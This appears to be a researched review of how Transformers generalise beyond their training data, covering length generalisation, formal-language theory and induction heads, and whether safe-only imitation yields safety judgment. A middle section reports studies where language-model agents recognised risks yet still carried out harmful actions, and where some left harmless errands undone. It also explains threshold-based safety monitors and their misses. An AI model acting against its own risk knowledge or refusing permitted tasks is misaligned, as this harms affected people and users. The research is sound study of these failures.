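# How Transformers generalise beyond their training data, and whether a model trained only on safe examples can recognise unsafe actions

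## Learning from demonstrations and meeting something new

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training examples. Most large language models and many recent robot controllers are Transformers, a type of neural network. Much of their training consists of copying, in which a training program adjusts the model until it predicts well what the writer or demonstrator did next in recorded text or behaviour. Models trained this way often behave sensibly in situations unlike any in the recordings, but sometimes fail in situations that look easy. This raises the questions of why a model trained by copying does well on new inputs at all, and whether one trained only on safe behaviour can tell which new actions are unsafe.

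### Predicting the next token

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed the Transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position that supplied the query then receives the weighted sum of the values. This operation, called attention, lets the position holding "it" take up information from the position holding "kettle", however many words lie between them. In a model that generates text, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions,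 and after the last layer the network gives a probability for every possible next token.

Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Training changes the network's weights so as to minimise the average of

−log p(next token | tokens so far)

over the training texts. A model that gave probability 0.9 to the token that really came next incurs a loss of about 0.1 at that position (with natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The cheapest way to bring the average down is to stop giving very low probabilities to things that writers actually do.

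### The same objective applied to actions

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation, on demonstrations. A demonstration records the situations that a demonstrator met and the actions the demonstrator took; the full sequence from the start of a task to its end is a trajectory. The most common form is behaviour cloning, which, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it, turns imitation into ordinary supervised prediction of the expert's action. With N recorded actions, it minimises

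L = −(1/N) Σ log p(actionᵢ | historyᵢ)

For a robot, the history may include camera images, joint positions and a written instruction. For a language model, the history is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Next-token prediction is therefore a special case of behaviour cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) set this out formally in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

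The formula depends only on the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action and has no term for consequences. A policy that shifts some probability towards a harmless alternative therefore has the same loss as one that shifts the same amount towards a collision. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low loss on held-out data does not guarantee success at the task. It adds that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can bring the robot to observations that no demonstration contains, and that such errors may accumulate over many steps.

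### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines data as out-of-distribution, or OOD, when they come from any other distribution. The term does not indicate whether the data are harmful. For example, a harmless recipe in an unfamiliar language may be OOD, and a familiar insult may not be.

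The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. For continuous quantities such as joint angles, any exact value has probability zero, so a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. The support is a property of the distribution, not of the finite file of examples. Most paragraphs that a language model is given do not appear word for word in its training file, but many could easily have been in it.

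Some shifts only change how often things occur. *Contextures* (2025) calls this subpopulation shift, where everything in the new distribution already lies in the support of the old one. It uses the term domain generalisation for cases where the new distribution may include inputs from outside that support. Suppose that 1% of a driving policy's demonstrations show snow, and that the car then moves to a place where half of all journeys are snowy. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a bound for this situation, assuming that the correct rule belongs to a suitably limited family of rules. The bound depends on the lowest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in use. For snow the ratio is 0.01 to 0.5, or one fiftieth, so the guarantee requires roughly fifty times as many examples. If the new distribution puts substantial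 weight on inputs that training could never produce, the ratio falls to zero and the theorem no longer applies. Aaronson and colleagues say that this is true of most of the cases people care about.

Novelty outside the support comes in several forms, and three of them have large literatures.

- **Longer inputs.** A model that has learned to add five-digit numbers meets six-digit numbers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, use this example of a model that can fit its training data perfectly and still lack the rule. Correct answers on inputs longer than any in training are called length generalisation.
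- **New combinations of known parts.** Each part occurred in training, but never together with this other part: a robot has handled red cups and blue plates, and now meets a blue cup.
- **New tasks.** The instruction or the examples in the prompt call for a procedure that the model never practised. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, study tasks made of T steps, each drawn from D known operations. Ten operations and five steps already make 100,000 tasks, far more than anyone would demonstrate one by one.

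These categories overlap, since a longer sum is also a new combination of familiar digits, but the distinction still matters in experiments. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on sequences made by adding two repeating patterns, then tested them separately on withheld pairings of familiar periods and on periods outside the training range. The models did badly on both tests. More data and larger models helped with the withheld pairings, but only marginally with the periods outside the range.

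### What the data leave open

Take three training points: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the added product is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Multiplying the product by a constant c gives a whole family of curves that fit the data perfectly and take the value 3 + 6c at x = 3, which can be any number at all. A fourth training point would exclude most of this family, but one more factor in the product builds another family that passes through all four. The training loss cannot choose between these curves, since every one of them has zero error.

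The same holds for rules that answer yes or no. Given any three different rules over an infinite set of inputs, at least two must agree on each input, because there are only two possible answers. Some pair must therefore agree on infinitely many inputs. If training draws only on those inputs, the learner receives the same data whichever of the two rules is correct. Yang and colleagues use this to show that a training distribution with infinite support can still leave a learner with a substantial error at least half the time, however many examples it sees, because none of the examples distinguishes the two rules.

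Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rule "answer cat for cats" fits these photographs, but so does "answer cat for cats if the pixel is red, and dog for cats if it is yellow". They note that a neural network can represent either rule about equally easily. Nobody expects a real classifier to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel, but this confidence must come from something other than the photographs, since both rules fit them.

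How a learner generalises beyond its training data depends partly on its inductive bias, its preference for some fitting functions over others. A learner restricted to straight lines, for example, returns y = x from the three points above. In a Transformer, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure all make some fitting functions easier to reach than others. Aaronson and colleagues analyse a preference for rules that depend on few features of the input. They prove that such rules carry over to a new distribution if the two distributions agree on the features that the correct rule and the learned rule use, even if they differ on all the others. The condition on the learned rule is essential, so a classifier that has come to rely on the pixel gets no guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, states more generally that the environments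 observed in training must be related to the one in which the model will work. Without such a relation, perfect behaviour on the training support need not constrain behaviour anywhere else.

The other source is breadth of data, which means the model has already seen examples of what appears to be new. Yang and colleagues also prove that if the training distribution gives every possible input some probability and the number of candidate rules is finite, enough examples will expose every difference between the rules. Web-scale training sets go some way towards this breadth, which makes successes hard to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text and had a reputation for coping with unfamiliar styles such as sketches. Retraining it on data that excluded the styles of the test images showed that a significant part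 of its earlier performance came from examples in those styles. Breadth also helps with inputs that really are new. In controlled experiments, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that diverse training domains were critical both for new domains and for new combinations, although adding some images of a domain did not always help with unseen kinds of object within it.

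### Monitors, false alarms and misses

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) describe the usual assumption in robotics that safety generalises from the training data, so a policy trained only on safe trajectories should behave safely. They fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on 300 expert demonstrations of picking up objects and putting them in a box. In the easiest task the arm frequently hit the table, and in the harder ones it often completed the job but knocked over obstacles. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives one explanation for failures of this kind: a cloned policy may not learn to handle risk when the demonstrations contain no risky situations.

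A common remedy is to add a monitor, which is a model or test that accepts or flags each action, input or output, often before it takes effect. Many monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector that flags x whenever its score φ(x) is below the threshold τ. For a cloned policy, an obvious score is log p(action | history), which is low for actions that the demonstrators would rarely have taken.

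A monitor raises a false alarm when it flags a safe action, and it makes a miss when it accepts an unsafe one. Raising τ in this scheme produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are unsafe, and that the monitor flags 1% of safe actions and misses 20% of unsafe ones. It then catches eight unsafe actions, accepts two and raises about 100 false alarms, so more than 90% of its flags are wrong.

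Safe examples are enough to set the false-alarm rate. An engineer can score a thousand safe actions held out from training and set the threshold τ just above the ten lowest scores. This gives about one false alarm per hundred safe actions, as long as new safe actions come from the same distribution. The miss rate depends on how unsafe actions would score, and safe-only training provides no unsafe actions to test.

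### Acting safely and judging an action

Doing a task safely and judging whether another agent's action is safe are different abilities. A policy trained to imitate careful drivers may stop at every crossing, but it only computes how probable each action is, and its training doesn't teach it to judge from that probability whether an action is safe. A model that judges safety must also handle situations that a careful driver would never get into.

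A model can also recognise a risk and still fail to avoid it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 risky trajectories of language models using simulated tools, and built three tests from each. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given an abstract description of the action, and in 78.2% of cases on average when given the actual record. When placed in the same situation just before the risky step, they continued safely in only 13.3% of cases.

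Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the gap remains. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on errands where the danger comes from a combination of facts. For example, one page says that a spa session uses a hot tub at 40 °C, and another says that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. When asked about the pages, models that reasoned before answering answered STOP on 90–97% of the harmful errands. When acting as agents, the same models carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered STOP to 81–89% of the harms they carried out. The proprietary models did harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of the five configurations also left at least a third of the harmless errands undone.

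Missing information does not seem to be the whole cause. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), internal interventions that strongly changed a model's stated safety judgment had much smaller and less reliable effects on which action it then preferred. These experiments show that a model's actions can differ from its safety judgments, but none used safe-only training, so they leave open whether a model can learn to judge safety from safe examples alone. If a model can already judge safety, a separate monitor can use that ability. When Tang and colleagues had a second instance of the same model criticise each proposed action using an abstract summary of the situation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe conduct rose from 18.3% to 79.6%.

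## Longer inputs than any seen in training

A Transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can process an input much longer than its training examples. Whether the answer is still correct depends heavily on the task. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to count from one number to another, for example answering the prompt "2, 5" with 2, 3, 4, 5. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost always right at length 100. But models trained the same way on addition, or on parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s), did no better than chance once the inputs were five tokens longer than the longest training example.

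### One short program for every length

Zhou and colleagues explained the difference with RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose instructions correspond to the operations of a Transformer. Some instructions apply a function to each position separately, and others gather information from earlier positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L, their restricted version, uses only small whole numbers and limits what a program may do with positions. A program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it may not, for example, halve a position number to find the middle of the input.

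They conjecture that a Transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single Transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, and a short RASP-L program for the task must exist. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. Counting models trained on sequences of only one length, which lack this variety, did not generalise at all.

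As the conjecture predicted, models extrapolated on four tasks with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols. In finding the most frequent symbol, even models trained on inputs of at most 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% at length 60, with 52 possible answers. Models did not extrapolate on addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, tasks for which Zhou and colleagues had no short program. But failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and RASP-L lacked the complete formal definition needed for such a proof.

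### C-RASP and an idealised learner

C-RASP, a language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is simple enough to reason about exactly. At each position i, a program holds true-or-false values and whole numbers. Its central operation is the prefix count:

C(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i at which B(j) is true

Here B is any true-or-false property that the program has already computed, such as "the symbol is a 1". Programs can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not".

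Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connected this language to learning. For each length n, their idealised learner receives the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. From all Transformers that have room for n tokens and reproduce those outputs exactly, it picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, heads, numerical precision and the size of the weights. The penalty also increases when attention between distant positions depends on position alone.

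If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some length N₀, any Transformer the learner picks after training on inputs up to length n/2 is correct on inputs up to length n. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs reach the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

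The theorem doesn't establish how large N₀ is, and it assumes a perfect search instead of ordinary training. Its predictions still matched experiments well. Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They studied 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule), found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The models generalised to the longer inputs only for the 13 languages with programs.

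### Why MAJORITY extrapolates and PARITY resists

MAJORITY asks whether a string of bits has at least as many 1s as 0s. A C-RASP program needs two counts and one comparison:

- C₁(i) = the number of 1s up to position i
- C₀(i) = the number of 0s up to position i
- the answer is yes if C₀(n) ≤ C₁(n), where n is the last position

A single attention head can do this work. If its queries and keys are all zero, every score is equal, and softmax gives each of the n positions the weight 1/n. If the value is +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, the head's output at the last position is

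(C₁ − C₀) / n

For 10110 this gives (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, so the answer is yes. For a string of 251 ones and 249 zeros it gives 2/500 = 0.004, which is still positive. The later layers only have to check the sign, so weights that work at length 5 also work at length 500, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish 0.004 from zero.

PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. A head with the value 1 for each 1 and 0 for each 0 outputs the fraction of 1s. A fraction of 0.3 means three 1s at length 10, which is odd, but six at length 20, which is even. Later layers would therefore need the length as well as the fraction, and would have to distinguish ever closer fractions as the input grows. As the number of 1s rises from 0 to n, the correct answer switches n times, but the output of a fixed feedforward network of the usual kind can change direction only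 up to a fixed number of times. A person would go through the string and flip a remembered bit at each 1, but this takes up to n steps in sequence, and the model has a fixed number of layers. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program recognises PARITY, even with some added information about positions.

They used a different argument to show that their guarantee doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. Suppose one person holds the first half of an input and another holds the second. For any task the guarantee covers, the first person can send a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and the second can then compute everything the model computes on the second half. Such a message can hold totals and counts, but not an arbitrary string of a thousand symbols.

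### Writing down intermediate steps

A model can do more computation than its fixed number of layers allows in one pass by writing out its working, because each new token brings another pass through the network. Zhou and colleagues put a label before each bit and trained models to write the label of every 1 with a sign showing whether the count of 1s so far was even ("+") or odd ("−"). Each step then needs only the last sign and the next 1. Most training runs solved PARITY perfectly at length 50 once the training inputs were longer than 35 bits. However, the format has to suit the architecture. On the most-frequent-symbol task, writing out the working in a way that seems natural to people made generalisation worse.

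*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program for PARITY that needs no labels. The program writes E, O, E, O and so on, for even and odd, until there are more marks than 1s in the input. The input 1101 has three 1s, so the program writes four marks and ends on O. Each step only compares two counts, as MAJORITY does, so the idealised learner would generalise. But when Kraus and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch to reason step by step, the models did not generalise to longer PARITY inputs. Generalisation improved when the researchers added "signpost" tokens, which are unique labels whose number grows with the input. So ordinary training may not find a C-RASP program even when one exists.

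### The effect of positional encodings

Attention has no information about order apart from the rule that each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. A positional encoding adds information about position. Absolute encodings add a separate vector for each position number. If every training input starts at position 1 and ends by position 50, the model never learns to use the vector for position 60, so Zhou et al. and Huang et al. shifted training inputs to random places in a longer window. Relative encodings make the attention score depend on the distance between two positions. Some models use no positional encoding.

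The choice of position encoding changes which programs a model can represent. One example is the rule "accept a string of a's if its length is even". If the absolute position vectors repeat every two positions, the vector at the last position shows whether the length is odd or even. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP can express this rule with such periodic information but not without it. This doesn't help with PARITY, because the 1s can appear at any mixture of odd and even positions.

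The best position encoding depends on the task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares nine schemes, each at three model sizes. Fixed wave-like (sinusoidal) encodings worked for looking up a symbol by its position number, as long as that number stayed within the range used in training. Relative encodings worked for finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol. On balanced strings of one type of bracket with no limit on nesting, only a model with no position encoding succeeded, and only in one of five training runs. Training could therefore find a general solution to this task, but rarely did.

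### How long the training strings must be

A practical guarantee would need to specify a length such that training on all strings up to that length makes the model correct at every length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP in general, even for programs of depth two, where one count depends on another. The same holds for two-layer Transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, because they recognise the same languages as C-RASP.

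If the right program has at most c symbols, the learner needs a length N such that any two programs of that size that express different rules disagree on some string no longer than N. It could then test every program of up to c symbols on all strings up to length N and keep any one that fits, because every program that fits would express the right rule.

Finding N is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they accept exactly the same strings. If N were computable, anyone could decide equivalence by running both programs on every string of length up to N. Conversely, an algorithm that could decide equivalence could discard the equivalent pairs from the finite list of pairs of programs with up to c symbols. For each remaining pair, it could try longer and longer strings until it found one that only one of the programs accepts. The length of the longest string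 it needed would be N.

Yang and colleagues then showed that equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every pair of C-RASP programs. Their proof turns equations into programs. The value of a variable is the number of times its letter appears, so a program can check x + y = z by comparing counts. To express a multiplication such as 2 × 3 = 6, they used a string that starts with two x's and continues with three identical blocks, each containing two z's, one y and some marker letters. The whole string therefore has two x's, three y's and six z's. A program can check that all the blocks have the right size using only prefix counts. So for any polynomial equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for all equations,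 a 1970 result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. Therefore no algorithm can tell in general whether a C-RASP program is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

This applies to the worst case over all programs of a given size, and individual tasks can be much easier. Earlier work had already given computable bounds for programs of depth one, including the one for MAJORITY.

The length needed is also bounded for Transformers that round all their numbers, including those inside attention, to a fixed number of bits. It is at most exponential in the precision, width and depth, and Yang and colleagues proved that some cases need exponential length. For example, a program can require exactly 1,000,000 a's, a number that takes only 20 binary digits to write, and no string of fewer than 1,000,000 symbols distinguishes that program from one that rejects everything. However, these Transformers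 can express MAJORITY only up to a limited length, because rounding eventually removes the small differences that determine the answer.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also accounted for the number of training strings, again for fixed precision. They described the difference between a learned model and the correct one as a chain of at most C irreversible steps, after which their outputs may differ. With random strings over an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol advances the chain with probability at least 1/s. In the worst case, only one string in s^C reaches the end of the chain at length C, but at least half do at length s × C. With two symbols and C = 10, doubling the length from 10 to 20 can therefore cut the number of strings needed by a factor of about 500.

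Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary Transformers tested at five times the training length. Models trained on longer strings often needed many fewer examples. However, the researchers kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, and the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic figures for standard number formats.

### Seven theories against experiments

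C-RASP is one of several mathematical theories of what Transformers can do, and their predictions differ. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of these theories on 19 tasks and proved the predictions that were missing from earlier work. The table shows what each theory predicts for three tasks and how often its predictions matched experiments with small Transformers. In "1-hop induction", the Transformer finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol that followed it. Attention circuits called induction heads perform this lookup.

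| Theory | Its picture of a Transformer | MAJORITY | PARITY | 1-hop induction | Matches, trained length | Matches, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head attends to one earlier position | hard | hard | easy | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | hard | hard | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits that can also compare sums | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
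| C-RASP | Each head averages evenly over the prefix | easy | hard | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange limited messages in a few rounds | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Limited information passes from earlier to later text | hard | easy | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Answers that depend on many single bits are hard to learn | easy | hard | none | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
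| Experiment | | easy | hard | easy | | |

In their first set of experiments, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 examples, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They graded a task easy if at least one of five runs reached 90% at size 256, on a scale where a constant guess scores zero. The second set tested length generalisation, requiring models trained on sizes 8 to 32 to stay above 90% at every tested size up to 256. The third set tested pretrained language models.

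Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. In the fixed-length experiments, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions across all theories were right, against 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of the gap arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, but a gap is also to be expected from how the "easy" predictions are made. Many rest on weights that someone designed by hand, which training may not find. Others come from theories that only set an upper limit on what Transformers can do, so "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

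PARITY shows that a theory can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. There are 256 strings of eight bits, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each of them about 256 times on average. The five models still got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right. Three theories predict that PARITY is hard because the Transformers they describe cannot express it. The experiment suggests that training failed instead, since a model of this size could in principle store 256 answers. Sensitivity comes closest to explaining this failure. Flipping any bit changes the answer to PARITY, whereas flipping a bit changes the answer to MAJORITY only when the vote is close. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that for functions as sensitive as PARITY, good settings of the weights are isolated, and small changes to the weights ruin them. The same architecture did learn parity over two or three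 fixed positions in a longer string, which has low sensitivity, though it rarely did so on long inputs.

On 1-hop induction, C-RASP was the only theory to predict failure. The lookup needs attention that gives high scores to positions matching the last symbol, whereas C-RASP can only take even averages. Altabaa and colleagues proved that, for a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, a C-RASP program needs on the order of 2^m/m symbols, while one ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to m. In the experiments, 5 of 27 combinations of encoding and model size generalised from length 32 to length 256 on 1-hop induction.

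This is a counterexample to C-RASP as a general theory of Transformers, but it doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem. The theorem guarantees success where a C-RASP program exists, but it doesn't rule out success elsewhere. It also covers only models with absolute positional encodings or none, whereas the models that succeeded here used relative encodings. The test strings also made the task easier. They used four symbols and never repeated one immediately, so the last symbol had an earlier occurrence within the previous 16 positions more than 99% of the time. A rule that looks only a short way back would therefore pass the 90% threshold without solving the task exactly. Chaining the lookup was much harder, as two hops worked only at size 8 and three hops never worked.

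### Pretrained models

Altabaa and colleagues gave the same tasks, except those with hidden positions, to five pretrained models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the newest, GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. With reasoning turned off, the only two of 17 tasks that the models reliably solved at size 128 were checking whether a symbol occurs in a list and checking whether a graph contains a given link. Small Transformers had failed the link task when training labelled only the final answer, but learned it when training labelled every link. As inputs grew, the pretrained models failed at MAJORITY and at looking up a symbol by position, two tasks that small Transformers had learned.

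None of the theories predicted the outcomes well. C-RASP matched 12 of the 17, more than any other theory, but labelling every task hard would have matched 15. These models' abilities depend not only on architecture but also on how text is split into tokens, the training data and later training. Reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort solved most tasks up to size 128, including PARITY, but not binary addition or the bracket tasks.

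Some architectural limits seem to survive pretraining. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters on copying, which can be expressed in C-RASP only when no symbol repeats. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly at lengths up to 50, but such lengths are so common in pretraining that they barely test a theory about extrapolation. On scrambled Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens, errors began mainly after tokens that had several different successors in the text, which is where the theory predicts difficulty. Pretraining had also made the models better at retrieving the symbol after a given one than the symbol before it, a difference the theory does not predict. Fine-tuning removed this difference on the tasks for which C-RASP guarantees length generalisation.

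### What the learners are told about wrong strings

All these guarantees assume that the training data establish whether each short string follows the rule. The learner of Huang and colleagues receives the correct output for every input up to a certain length. The learner of Yang and colleagues receives a complete list of the strings up to length N that follow the rule, so any short string missing from the list must break it. With safe-only training, an action missing from the data may be unsafe, or it may be safe but unrecorded, so the guarantees do not apply.

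In their bracket experiments, Altabaa and colleagues trained only on correctly nested strings, because it is hard to invent incorrect strings that a model can't reject by some shortcut. This looks closer to safe-only training, but the training targets listed every symbol that could legally come next. After "([", the target allowed "(", "[" and "]", and so marked ")" as wrong. A recorded demonstration contains only the symbol that actually followed, such as "]", and doesn't show whether ")" was forbidden or "(" would have been allowed.

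## New combinations and new tasks

Besides longer inputs, Transformers may have to handle new combinations of familiar parts and entirely new tasks. In small models, researchers have traced success on such inputs to particular circuits. Whether a model learns these circuits or memorises its training data instead depends largely on how varied the data are.

### How an induction head works

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this ability in language models by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The paper attributed the ability to induction heads, the circuits that perform the 1-hop induction lookup described above.

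Given the input A B … A, an induction head predicts B, even if A and B never occurred together in training. This takes two attention layers. On the input A B C D A, they work as follows:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it and copies that symbol into a spare part of its own vector. Position 2 now holds B together with a copy of A, position 3 holds C with a copy of B, and so on.
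2. In the second layer, the query from the last position is its own symbol, A. The keys are the copied symbols, so the query matches position 2.
3. The second layer passes on the symbol that position 2 itself holds, which is B, and the model predicts B.

The circuit works for any A and B because it only checks whether two symbols are the same. If x is the vector of the last symbol and y is the vector of a copied symbol, the trained weights give a score of roughly λ x · y, where λ is a positive constant. For vectors of equal length, the score is highest when y equals x. Weights trained to match one set of symbols can therefore match others.

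The head also has to favour a match strongly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes a simplified model in which a matching position gets e^m times the weight of any other position, where m is a number that training adjusts. With one match among 50 positions, m = 2 gives the match 13% of the attention, while m = 10 gives it 99.8%. If there are several matches, the head averages over them, so when B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, the head gives B a probability of two thirds.

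Training has no obvious way to find this circuit, because each layer's part is almost useless without the other. Gibson and colleagues calculated that weak regularities in their training sequences begin to strengthen both parts. For example, the next symbol was slightly more likely than usual to be the one from two steps earlier, which rewards attention to the previous position even before the second layer uses it. When the researchers removed this regularity, attention to the previous position grew more slowly at first, as their theory predicted. Once both parts are strong enough, the loss drops abruptly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay this drop.

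### How layers combine their parts

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small Transformers on sequences of 64 symbols in which a random segment of 10 to 19 symbols occurred twice, surrounded by random filler. Some symbols were much more common than others. In the test sequences, all symbols were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 symbols long.

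A model with one attention layer learned only which symbols were common. A model with two layers learned this first too, which reduced its errors on familiar sequences but not on the test sequences. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors fell sharply on both. At the same time, the directions in which the first layer wrote its output aligned with the directions that the second layer used for matching. When the repeated segments in the training data came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model did not learn to copy new segments within 20,000 steps. With small pools, it memorised the segments instead.

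Song and colleagues tested whether large language models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B use the same mechanism. They identified induction heads by showing each model a block of random tokens twice, then disabled the 50 heads that best fitted the pattern. In one task, the prompt gave examples that sorted objects into sports, plants and animals. The models still did this well without these heads. But when arbitrary symbols replaced the three category names, removing these heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. The researchers suggest that the models answer ordinary prompts from memorised associations, but must work out the meaning of an arbitrary symbol from the prompt.

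This contrast between familiar and unfamiliar prompts did not hold for school mathematics with written working. Removing 250 induction heads cut Llama 2 70B's score from 59% to 1% on ordinary problems and from 87% to 10% on versions with symbols in place of names. Removing 250 random heads left it at 50% and 76%. Written solutions often repeat a result from one line in the next, so even familiar problems may need induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to use the context.

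Large models have many heads that attend to the previous token and many induction heads, spread over different layers. Song and colleagues found that these heads share a format. Exchanging the matching weights among induction heads hardly affected copying, whereas replacing them with weights from random heads damaged it. They then identified a small set of directions, 50 in GPT-2, that the induction heads use for matching. Blocking those directions in a quarter of all heads greatly reduced accuracy, but restricting the same heads to those directions did little harm. A head in an early layer can therefore supply information to many later heads, including ones it did not combine with on a particular training example.

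A model that can do a step once may still fail when a problem needs that step many times. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on networks of up to 32 variables, where each variable either had a given value or was calculated from others by addition, subtraction or multiplication. Standard Transformers that wrote out their working could solve slightly larger networks, but their accuracy fell rapidly as the networks grew further. To get perfect answers on networks several times larger than those in training, the researchers had to change both the model and its training. The new model ran the same layers repeatedly, more often for larger problems, and stored intermediate results as discrete symbols. In training, it also received the correct intermediate values and learned to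 correct its own errors. The researchers found that it used a two-step lookup similar to an induction head, in which one layer retrieved the names of the variables it needed and the next retrieved their values.

### When separate skills combine correctly

None of these experiments proves that a combination of skills will give the right answer. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, prove this for a simpler case, in which the parts are complete models and the combination takes place in their next-token probabilities. There is a base model p_b and there are specialists p₁ to p_k, such as copies of the base model with extra training. For each possible next token, the combined model computes

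p = (1/Z) × p_b × (p₁/p_b) × … × (p_k/p_b)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In logarithms, the products become sums, so each specialist simply adds its own departure from the base model.

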